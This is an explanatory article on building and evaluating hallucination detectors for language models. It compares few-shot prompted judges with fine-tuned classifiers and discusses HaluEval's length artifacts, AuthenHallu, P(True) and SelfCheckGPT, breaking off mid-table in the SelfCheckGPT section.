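# Few-shot prompting of language models as hallucination detectors: reliability, sensitivity to examples, and comparison with fine-tuned classifiers

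## What a hallucination detector decides, and the two ways to build one

A large language model's output usually reads well, but it may contain hallucinations, which are content that the source text does not support or, when there is no source, that the facts do not support. A hallucination detector is a program that flags output containing a hallucination. Developers use detectors to grade models for accuracy and to reward accurate text during training, as Seo, Han and colleagues note in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025).

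There are two main ways to build a hallucination detector. A prompted detector is a general language model whose input, the prompt, includes an instruction to judge whether a text has support. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The prompt may also include demonstrations, which are labelled examples. Prompting with no demonstrations is called zero-shot, and prompting with a small number is called few-shot. A trained detector is a model, usually a smaller one, that developers have fine-tuned by adjusting its weights on labelled examples of supported and unsupported text. Writing five demonstrations takes perhaps an afternoon, while labelling ten thousand answers takes a team of annotators and a budget, so it matters how well a detector can work with only a few demonstrations.

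An invented news item shows what either kind has to do:

Harwick town council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street footbridge for repairs. Engineers found corrosion in two of its steel supports last month. Work will begin in March and cost £340,000.

Suppose a language model summarises it like this:

> Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Street footbridge after engineers found corrosion in its supports. The repairs will begin in March and take six weeks.

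The article supports everything in the summary except the six weeks. The article is the grounding document, the text the detector checks the output against. In other settings, the grounding document is a set of retrieved passages or the result of a tool call.

### Supported, and true

The six weeks may well be right, since the council could have announced the schedule and the reporter left it out. The reporter could also have copied the price wrongly, in which case a summary that repeats £340,000 is fully supported by the article but false. Support and truth are therefore different properties, and anyone building a detector has to choose which one to test.

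Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, picked support. By their definition a summary contains a hallucination if some span of its words has no support in the input document; paraphrases don't count, nor does anything a reader can infer. One of their cases is a BBC article about the London mayoral race that never mentions the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", and so did the human-written one. The year is correct, and under the definition it is a hallucination all the same. (They did not think every such addition a fault: they defended background knowledge in summaries as long as it is accurate.)

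They also split hallucinations by origin. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what is in the document, as "the repairs will begin in May" would. An extrinsic one adds something that is not there, like the six weeks. Later papers use these terms differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for text inconsistent with the model's training data. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses it for answers not grounded in the supplied context and keeps "intrinsic" for errors that come from the model's own knowledge. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Other definitions combine support and truth, such as the one in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), which covers text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support.

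Support is much easier to test than truth. A person can check whether the article supports "six weeks" by reading three sentences, which takes half a minute. To check whether the claim is true, the same person has to call the council, and the answer may change if the work overruns. Bang and colleagues explain the difference in terms of an oracle, the authority that determines the right answer. Checking truth requires an oracle outside the system, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, whereas anyone who has the input can check for a conflict with it. In their example, a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and the question asks where the Games were held according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be true but still a hallucination, because it conflicts with the document. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification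 for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about the model that does the checking. When the evidence is in its input, the model performs a constrained consistency check and depends less on its own stored knowledge.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a source supports a statement by putting "According to P" in front of the statement, where P is the source, and asking whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the result. "According to the article, the repairs will take six weeks" fails this test. They do not judge whether the statement is factually true, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate check.

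A stricter formal scheme gives a different answer on this very summary. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, start from a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim $c$ in an output $y$, written in response to an input $x$, then gets a value:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

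Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In their opening example, a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, and correct if the real world is. The claim about six weeks, however, is unknown unless one treats the article as complete and anything it omits as false. Liu and colleagues do not automatically count unknown claims as hallucinations, whereas Maynez and colleagues count any claim without support. Detector builders mostly follow Maynez and colleagues. *CLATTER* (2025), for example, allows a single "not supported" label to cover both claims the source contradicts and claims it neither supports nor contradicts.

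Checking a statement against a source can still be difficult. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The total is correct, but a checker has to add the times and know that these three films are the trilogy. Seo and colleagues sort doubtful cases into ambiguities of knowledge, language, context and number, such as whether "1000" matches a document's "1000.3". How much inference to allow is a convention that differs between datasets. A detector can get this convention from a written rule, demonstrations or training data.

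### The parts of a few-shot prompt

For the footbridge summary, a complete few-shot prompt could run as follows, from top to bottom.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the document supports everything in the summary. Use only the document. |
| Label definitions | SUPPORTED: every detail is in the document or follows from it. UNSUPPORTED: at least one detail is missing from the document or conflicts with it. |
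| Demonstration | Document: The museum reopened on Friday after a two-year refit. Summary: The museum is open again after a refit that lasted two years. Label: SUPPORTED |
| Demonstration | Document: Fire damaged a bakery in Leith on Sunday night. Summary: A faulty oven started a fire that damaged a bakery in Leith. Label: UNSUPPORTED |
| Case | Document: the three sentences about the footbridge. Summary: the two sentences to check. |
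| Output format | Reply with one label and nothing else. |

The instruction, which *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) calls the directive, sets the task, and the label definitions set the boundary between the labels. The demonstrations show how to apply that boundary. The museum pair shows that a paraphrase is acceptable. In the bakery pair, the summary adds a plausible cause that the document lacks, the same kind of error as the six weeks. If that summary had flatly contradicted the document instead, the definitions would still cover added details, but no demonstration would show one. The output format is mainly for the software that reads the reply, since a one-word label is easier to count than a paragraph.

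Prompts in real use follow the same plan with variations. The few-shot template of Seo and colleagues opens with "Determine whether the provided statement is attributable to the document" and gives a rule for each of three labels: attributable, not attributable and contradictory. It also requires step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, with tags to distinguish information extracted from the document from the model's inferences. The demonstrations and the case to be judged come last. This order is also common outside detectors. In the application prompts analysed in *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), developers tend to put the directive near the start and examples at the end.

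Deleting the demonstrations turns a few-shot prompt into a zero-shot one, but researchers sometimes compare prompts that differ in other ways too. Seo and colleagues took their zero-shot template from an earlier project. It tells the model to accept a statement that the document strongly implies, while their few-shot template tells it to reject a statement if any information is missing. A difference in scores between two such prompts may come from the demonstrations or from the rule, and the scores alone don't show which.

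What the demonstrations do inside the model goes by the name of in-context learning, a term that Brown, Mann and colleagues made popular in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given all the text before it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write the prompt as a series of queries $q$ and answers $a$, with optional instructions $I$ in front and the new query $q_*$ at the end. The detector's verdict then depends on

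$$p(\text{label} \mid I, q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_k, a_k, q_*;\ \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The museum and the bakery sit to the right of the bar, among the conditions. They can raise or lower the probability of UNSUPPORTED, but $\theta$ is the same before, during and after the call. If the next call leaves them out, no trace of them remains.

Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learning" misleading here, because the examples may only specify a task that the model could already do. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns something new from its prompt or recognises a pattern from training. In hallucination detection, the examples seem more likely to specify the task than to teach it. A capable model has been trained on many texts that agree or conflict with one another, but not on where a particular user draws the line between supported and unsupported claims.

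Using demonstrations also requires decisions that a zero-shot prompt does not. Schulhoff and colleagues list six: the number of demonstrations, their order, the balance of labels, whether the labels must be correct, the format, and the similarity to the case being judged. The context window also limits how many demonstrations fit. Brown and colleagues typically fitted 10 to 100 into a window of 2,048 tokens, but each demonstration for a detector includes a whole document.

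### Trained detectors and the data they need

Fine-tuning compares the model's output on each labelled example with the correct label and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the input contains only the case to be classified, without the examples. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

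Many trained detectors are encoders, networks that turn a text into numbers for a classifier without generating text. One common design uses natural language inference, the task of labelling how two texts relate. The grounding document, or a passage from it, is the premise, and the statement to check is the hypothesis. The encoder gives a probability to each of three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. With the footbridge article as premise, "the repairs will take six weeks" should come out neutral and "the repairs will begin in May" as a contradiction. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses an encoder of this kind, DeBERTa-v3-Large, which has 435 million weights. Its training data were five general collections of labelled sentence pairs, so nobody had to gather hallucinations for it, but such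 pairs may not resemble a chatbot's answer beside a long document.

An encoder can also label every token. Kovács and Recski give theirs the context, question and answer as one sequence and train it to label each answer token 0 if supported or 1 if hallucinated. Context and question tokens do not count towards the training error. When the trained detector runs, it joins neighbouring answer tokens whose probability of being hallucinated exceeds 0.5 into a span, which for the footbridge summary should be "six weeks" or something close to it. This design needs the most laborious labels, because someone has to mark the exact wrong words. Kovács and Recski used RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 model-written answers, summaries and business descriptions in which human annotators had marked those words.

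A language model can supply such labels more cheaply by writing faulty answers on request. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) trained a small classifier on hallucinated answers that a model had generated with token labels attached. Hallucinations are called induced when someone tells a model to make them or edits them in. Natural hallucinations are the ones a model makes while doing its task, and a detector trained on induced hallucinations may not recognise them.

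In the remaining design, developers fine-tune a small generative model on examples that each contain a document, a claim and a verdict, sometimes with a written rationale. The model then writes its verdict, as a prompted detector would. Seo and colleagues test one such model, MiniCheck 7B, whose training set combines existing inference data with synthetic examples from a far larger model.

All these designs can absorb quirks of a narrow training set and do worse outside it, a weakness Brown and colleagues point to in fine-tuning generally. This is why it matters whether a test is in-domain, using the kind of data the detector trained on, or a transfer test, using another kind. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights, as Luo and colleagues observe, and the owners of many large models do not give it. A prompted detector avoids both difficulties, but every call has to include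 the demonstrations again.

### Answers, claims and spans

A detector that works at the response level gives one verdict for the whole output: the footbridge summary is unsupported. That may be enough to block an answer, but it gives an editor no idea what to fix. Claim-by-claim judging first breaks the output into small statements and checks them separately. The summary yields four:

- Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Street footbridge.
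- Engineers found corrosion in the footbridge's supports.
- The repairs to the footbridge will begin in March.
- The repairs to the footbridge will take six weeks.

A language model usually does the splitting, and it can make mistakes before any checking starts. The phrase "the repairs" in the summary is unclear on its own, so the list above names the footbridge. Rashkin and colleagues add context in the same way when they read "he was 25 years old", in a dialogue about George Harrison's first solo album, as a statement about Harrison's age at its release. Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true". Oukelmoun and colleagues instruct their splitter to copy claims verbatim, to keep it from correcting errors that the detector should find.

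The detector then has to combine the verdicts on individual claims, and the choice of formula can change the result. Suppose an encoder gives the first three claims a 0.95 probability of support and the fourth, about the six weeks, 0.05, with a negligible chance of contradiction for all four. *HalluScan* (2026) subtracts the average support from one, which gives 0.275, so the summary passes at a cut-off of 0.5. Oukelmoun and colleagues score each claim by its highest probability of support anywhere in the document minus its highest probability of contradiction. They then subtract the geometric mean of the scores (here the fourth root of their product) from one, which gives 0.545, so the summary fails at the same cut-off.

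They also give the whole response the maximum score of 1 if the contradiction of any claim equals or outweighs its support. "The repairs will begin in May" would be enough on its own to give the summary that score. An added detail, however, can be missed. With seven more well-supported claims in the summary, the score falls to about 0.27 and the added six weeks go undetected.

Span-level judging marks the exact words that are wrong. In one RAGTruth case that Kovács and Recski reproduce, an answer about quartiles has "highest 75%" where the source has "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)", and the annotator marked only "highest 75%". Span-level scoring measures how many characters the detector's span shares with the annotator's. If the annotator marks "six weeks" (9 characters, counting the space) and the detector marks "take six weeks" (14), the detector covers the whole annotated span, but only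 9/14 of its own span is correct. Response-level scoring would give the same detector full credit.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a detector checks 200 summaries, of which people have found 40 to contain a hallucination.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 54 | 146 | 200 |

All the usual measures come from these four inner cells.

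| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags | 30/40 = 75% |
| Specificity | share of sound outputs that it passes | 136/160 = 85% |
| Precision | share of flagged outputs that really are hallucinated | 30/54 = 55.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | 80% |
| F1, hallucinated label | harmonic mean of precision and recall for that label | 63.8% |
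| F1, sound label | the same, with "sound" as the label to find | 88.9% |
| Macro F1 | average of the two F1 scores | 76.4% |

The harmonic mean of two numbers, $2ab/(a+b)$, stays close to the smaller one, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the highest-confidence cases. For the sound label, precision is 136/146 and recall is 136/160.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 83% here. A program that labels every summary sound would score 80%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, which is why researchers prefer balanced accuracy when one label is much more common than the other. Its F1 would be 88.9% on the sound label, the same as the real detector's, but zero on the hallucinated label, giving a macro F1 of 44.4%. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which label it is for. It also doesn't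 carry over to a test set with a different share of errors, because precision falls as errors become rarer even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

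## HaluEval: detecting errors that a model was told to make

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is a popular test for hallucination detectors, built mostly from induced errors, which are errors that a model was told to make. ChatGPT was instructed to write 30,000 wrong texts as counterparts to 30,000 right ones. Trained detectors score far higher on these induced errors than on natural ones, and much of the difference seems to come from how the wrong texts were produced.

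### How ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers

The right texts came from three existing datasets: answers to questions from HotpotQA, replies from conversations in OpenDialKG, and summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 10,000 of each. For every item, ChatGPT received the source material, the right text and an instruction to write something that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The instruction listed types of error and gave demonstrations. The four types for questions were contradicting the source, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion the source doesn't support. In one demonstration, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT also had to make the wrong answer no more than about five words longer than the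 right one.

ChatGPT wrote two wrong versions of each item, one from a single long instruction and one from an instruction spread over a conversation. Li and colleagues then prompted ChatGPT to pick the better version, which they expected to be harder to detect. No annotator checked the result. A "hallucinated" label in this part of HaluEval therefore means that ChatGPT was told to make an error, and the label could be wrong if ChatGPT failed to make one.

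HaluEval also has 5,000 natural cases. Li and colleagues took general requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset, sampled three ChatGPT replies to each, and kept the requests whose replies differed most. Three people labelled each reply, and 977 of the 5,000 (19.5%) contained a hallucination.

### Scores in 2023

Li and colleagues asked eleven models whether a text contained a hallucination, showing either the right or the wrong version at random. These are the accuracies of four of them, in percent:

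| Task | ChatGPT | Claude 2 | GPT-3 | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 62.59 | 69.78 | 49.21 | 49.60 |
| Dialogue | 72.40 | 64.73 | 50.02 | 43.99 |
| Summaries | 58.53 | 57.75 | 51.23 | 49.55 |
| General requests | 79.44 | 75.00 | 72.72 | 20.46 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the first three rows. ChatGPT's higher score in the last row is slightly below the 80.5% that a program would get by passing every reply. Llama 2's 20.46% is close to what a program would get by flagging every reply.

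All these scores come from few-shot prompts, with demonstrations for each kind of error. Li and colleagues didn't run the same prompts without demonstrations, so their results can't show whether the demonstrations helped.

The prompt for questions also left out the source passage and told the model to use its "world knowledge", so it tested whether answers were true rather than whether the passage supported them. When Li and colleagues added facts retrieved from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 62.59% to 76.83% on questions, but only from 72.40% to 73.80% on dialogue. Asking for reasoning steps raised accuracy on summaries to 61.21% but lowered it to 59.58% on questions and 71.39% on dialogue.

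In one variant, ChatGPT saw the right and wrong texts together and had to tell them apart. Its accuracy on questions fell to 49.19%, no better than chance. Li and colleagues suggested that the two texts were so similar that they confused the model. Later work found that the wrong answers are easy to tell from the right ones, which makes that explanation doubtful, at least for questions.

### A fine-tuned model at F1 0.996

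*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted and trained detectors on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which has 20,000 answers, half of them induced hallucinations. The prompted detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its prompt contained the source passage and definitions of the two labels, and asked the model to think step by step before giving a verdict. The few-shot version added three examples, drawn at random from the validation cases that the model had misjudged. For a third version, an automatic tool from Anthropic rewrote the few-shot prompt.

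The trained detector was Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, zero-shot | 0.783 | 0.872 | 0.825 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, few-shot | 0.772 | 0.892 | 0.828 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewritten prompt | 0.790 | 0.903 | 0.843 |
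| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

The three random demonstrations barely changed Claude's accuracy, which went from 81.5% to 81.4%. With them, Claude caught a few more hallucinations but also raised a few more false alarms. Researchers have searched for better examples in other experiments on HaluEval.

The closer comparison for Claude's 81.5% is ChatGPT's 76.83% with retrieved facts, a gap of about five points. ChatGPT's 62.59% from 2023 is a poor baseline for measuring progress, because Claude had the source passage and ChatGPT did not.

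Mistral's score also has a weakness, because Chen and colleagues chose its cut-off using the test answers, which tends to inflate F1. This hardly matters here, because Mistral's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The fine-tuned model separates HaluEval's two groups almost perfectly. It is less clear whether it does this by checking answers against the passage, since models fine-tuned with the same recipe on natural errors scored below 0.7 F1.

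### What gives the induced answers away

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a plot. They used a DeBERTa model trained on natural language inference to turn each example into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. They then used UMAP to reduce each list to a point on a flat map, keeping similar examples close together. The hallucinated answers are separate from the sound ones on the HaluEval map, but the two groups mix on the maps for RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, two collections of natural errors.

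The training labels guided the layout of all three maps, so some separation is expected. But the same procedure didn't separate the natural errors. The plot shows that an embedding captures some property of the text that separates HaluEval's groups, but not which property it is.

Authorship is an obvious candidate, because HaluEval takes its sound answers from an existing dataset and its hallucinated ones from ChatGPT, so the two groups can differ in style as well as correctness. Suppose a test item made this way asked when the repairs in the footbridge article will begin. The sound answer might be "March", and ChatGPT's wrong one "The repairs to the footbridge are due to begin in May." A classifier could flag the second because it is a full sentence, without comparing May with the article. This rule would work well on every item made the same way but would be useless on a chatbot that also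 gives its correct answers in full sentences.

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, tested how well such a rule works. They found that HaluEval's correct answers to questions are mostly short names, while the hallucinated ones are long sentences. Scoring 10,000 answers by word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.970. When they removed answers until there were equal numbers of correct and hallucinated ones at every length, 1,108 of the 10,000 were left.

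ChatGPT's limit of about five extra words evidently didn't prevent this. Even within that limit, a hallucinated answer could be much longer than a correct one-word answer, such as "Conservative" in one of Li and colleagues' examples. Their recognition prompt has the same pattern. In the only pair of demonstrations they print for questions, the correct answer is three words long and the hallucinated one is twenty-two.

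Longer answers are also somewhat more likely to be wrong when the errors are natural. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports this for answers by a Mistral model, which another language model judged for correctness. But the signal can be much weaker. Volodichev and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.702 from word count on RAGTruth's question answering and 0.574 on TRIVIA+.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) also blame the wording. They report an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval from comparing the answer texts alone. Their result is weaker evidence here because they describe HaluEval as putting the right and wrong answers in the same prompt, which Li and colleagues did only in the side-by-side variant.

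Not all simple measures work well on the induced errors. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a check based on embeddings and natural language inference on 629 HaluEval examples. When the cut-off was set to catch about 95% of the hallucinations, the check also flagged every sound answer, for an accuracy of 47.5%. An untrained check like this has no information about the form that answers with each label usually take. A fine-tuned model can learn that form from thousands of examples, but a prompted model has little chance of picking it up from three demonstrations.

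If length explains much of the trained detector's lead, the lead should shrink once length is no longer informative. Volodichev and colleagues provide a partial test. On HaluBench, a larger collection that includes their length-balanced answers, they compared nine prompted models of 4 to 9 billion parameters with trained probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a language model whose weights stay fixed.

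The best probe on a 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.776, compared with 0.755 for the best prompted model, which was given eight demonstrations. The probe led by about 2 points, whereas Chen and colleagues found a lead of 17. The models differ from theirs and fewer than a fifth of the 6,008 remaining answers came from HaluEval, so this isn't a rerun of their experiment, but the direction is what one would expect.

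### From HaluEval to scientific claims

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a DeBERTa encoder on 21,000 examples from HaluEval's three induced tasks. Before this training, a DeBERTa model trained on general natural language inference had an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.650 on HaluEval. Afterwards, the detector reached an F1 of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977 on 4,500 test examples. Chundru and Biswas then deleted the source text from the test inputs and reran the detector.

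| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Chundru and Biswas conclude that the detector reasons about entailment and doesn't exploit surface patterns. The summarization results support this conclusion, because without the article the detector did only a little better than a program that flagged everything, which would get an F1 of 0.667 since half of the examples are hallucinated. The question-answering results are evidence against the conclusion. Removing the source lowered the score by only one point, even though the detector could no longer check whether the source supported the answer. They suggest that the detector noticed implausible names and numbers. It may have, but the length of the answers would be enough to explain the score.

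Chundru and Biswas also retrained the detector on less data. Its F1 was 0.01 with 2,100 examples, 0.70 with about 5,300, and 0.82 with half the data. They call about 5,000 examples sufficient for a usable detector. This seems generous, since flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.667, barely below 0.70.

For the transfer test, Chundru and Biswas used SciFact, a set of biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts. They counted a claim as sound if the abstract supported it and as hallucinated if the abstract contradicted it. On 106 test claims, the detector trained on HaluEval got an F1 of 0.517, an accuracy of 34.9% and an AUROC of 0.515. Chundru and Biswas note that it flagged nearly every claim. The accuracy and F1 match those of a program that flags all 106 claims, if 37 of them are contradicted (accuracy is then 37/106, or 34.9%, and F1 is 74/143, or 0.517). The detector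 could not tell the two groups apart, so its F1 should not be read as partial success.

We can't tell from this experiment whether the induced training data caused the failure, because SciFact also differs from HaluEval in subject and vocabulary, and its claims aren't a chatbot's answers. Vocabulary does matter. PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers, reached an F1 of 0.627 and an AUROC of 0.808 after fine-tuning on only 484 SciFact examples. DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the same examples, reached an F1 of 0.488 and an AUROC of 0.582. Chundru and Biswas didn't test a prompted model on these claims, so their results don't show whether a few demonstrations would have done better.

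Transfer in the opposite direction works better, at least for questions. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained only on RAGTruth's natural errors reached AUROCs between 0.837 and 0.943 on HaluEval's questions. For three of the four models probed, they scored higher on these questions than on RAGTruth itself. AUROCs were lower for dialogue (0.682 to 0.804) and summaries (0.643 to 0.704).

HaluEval's questions are therefore easy even for a detector trained without induced errors. One possible reason is that hallucinated answers are longer in RAGTruth's question-answering data too, so a probe trained there could learn to favor short answers, which could help it even more on HaluEval.

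### Errors from real conversations

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a benchmark built from conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. It contains no induced errors or questions written for research. After filtering for English, length and safety, the researchers grouped the conversations by topic, dropped topics where errors are hard to judge, such as story writing and coding, and took a representative sample of 400. Each conversation has two questions and two answers. People labelled all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 251, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% on mathematics and number problems.

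Six open models then judged the answers without demonstrations.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.91% | 63.28% | 64.54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.67% | 53.87% | 72.11% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.76% | 53.88% | 49.80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.57% | 54.42% | 49.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.77% | 56.93% | 45.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.46% | 61.95% | 27.89% |

Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 47.8%. Three of the six models scored only slightly higher than that, and Mistral-7B scored lower. Majority votes among several models didn't beat the best single model. Showing the models the earlier part of the conversation raised Qwen-3-32B's F1 to 64.27% but lowered the F1 of the other five.

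The 63.9% here is far below Mistral's 99.6% on HaluEval, but the two tests differ in almost every way. Mistral had thousands of labelled examples from the dataset it was tested on, while the model that scored 63.9% had none. AuthenHallu also has no grounding document, so a model has to judge most answers from its own knowledge. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 conflict with facts about the world. Another 85 conflict with the user's request, as when someone asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes the drug instead. Such an answer could be entirely true, so a detector of unsupported claims would be right to pass it.

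The prompted Claude's F1 of 0.825 on HaluEval is a somewhat fairer comparison because it was also zero-shot. But F1 falls when errors are rarer. Claude's precision and recall imply that it correctly accepted about 76% of HaluEval's hallucination-free answers. If it kept the same sensitivity and specificity on a set with 31.4% hallucinations, its F1 would be about 0.73, so roughly half of the 19-point gap to Qwen-3-32B would appear even if the two detectors were equally good. The rest could come from the model, the missing source text or the kind of errors.

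Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target on AuthenHallu either. Three trained annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and one person labelled the other 200. When Ren and colleagues scored the three annotators against one another, the average F1 was 73.8%. Qwen-3-32B scored about ten points lower. Ren and colleagues didn't test few-shot prompts or a trained detector, so it is unknown whether either would close that gap.

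## P(True) and SelfCheckGPT: models checking their own answers

AuthenHallu's answers come without a document to check them against, as is normal for a chatbot. Two early methods use the model that wrote an answer to check it. P(True) shows the model its answer and asks whether the answer is true. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer again several times and tests whether the new answers agree with the first. Both methods look for false statements rather than unsupported ones.

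### How P(True) works

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, computed P(True) in three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. Each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the answer can differ from run to run.
2. A second prompt repeats the question, gives the answer as a "Proposed Answer" and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False.
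3. The probability that the model gives to "(A)" as the next token is the score.

A low score marks a likely error, and the user chooses the cut-off. The second prompt doesn't show who wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically can't distinguish their own tokens from tokens that someone else supplied, so the same prompt works on another model's answers.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school maths problems and short programs. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

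### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be correct. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, and two detectors score the answers as follows.

| | Correct answers | Detector A's score | Detector B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten answers | 8 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Other ten answers | 3 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

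Detector A is perfectly calibrated. Detector B is overconfident, by 0.15 on the first ten answers and 0.55 on the rest. The average of these gaps, 0.35, is its expected calibration error. (Kadavath and colleagues sort real scores into ten groups of equal size and average the gaps in the same way.)

Both detectors rank the answers in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But with a cut-off of 0.5, detector A passes the first ten answers and flags the others, which classifies 15 of the 20 correctly. Detector B passes all 20, and only 11 of those classifications are correct. A badly calibrated detector can therefore have low accuracy even when its scores contain useful information.

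The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. Detector A gets 0.185 and detector B gets 0.348.

### What demonstrations and sampled answers changed

Kadavath and colleagues put 20 random examples from the same task into the prompt for the few-shot version of P(True). This mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC. In the table's terms, the examples moved the scores from B's column towards A's. A user with some labelled examples could get part of the same benefit by moving the cut-off. Other researchers measure a model's leaning towards one label on a neutral input, then correct for it.

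The prompt that Kadavath and colleagues call zero-shot contains six fixed, labelled examples, three true and three false, covering trivia, arithmetic and fill-in-the-blank sentences. They therefore compare six general examples with 20 from the task itself, which can't show what happens with no examples. With the six general examples, P(True) was typically close to 0.5. On arithmetic, the largest model gave almost every answer a P(True) above 0.5, whether the answer was right or wrong.

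They also tried showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them. Their example question asks who the third US president was. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. The alternatives clearly helped on tasks with short answers, but helped less on programs and maths solutions.

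Combining 20 demonstrations with the five sampled answers gave the best Brier score on every task. But on programs and maths problems, the answers that passed the 0.5 cut-off were more often correct with the six fixed examples than with the 20 from the task. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the length of these answers may be the reason.

Nearly all these results are for models trained only to predict text. Chatbots receive further training on human feedback, and one such model was badly calibrated on three other tests. Dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities made the probabilities less extreme and largely fixed the problem.

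### How SelfCheckGPT works

P(True) needs access to token probabilities, which the owners of some models don't provide. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, designed a check that needs only text. The model gives its main answer and then $N$ more answers to the same question. For each sentence $i$ of the main answer and each extra answer $n$, a language model receives the extra answer as context and has to say whether it supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as $x_i^n = 0$, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

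$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

Each of these checks is a zero-shot judgement of support, with an extra answer in place of the grounding document. Manakul and colleagues also built other versions, including one that uses a natural language inference encoder for the comparison.

Suppose someone asks a model about the Mill Street footbridge without giving it the news article, and then collects five extra answers.

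| Sentence in the main answer | Extra answers that support it | Score | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
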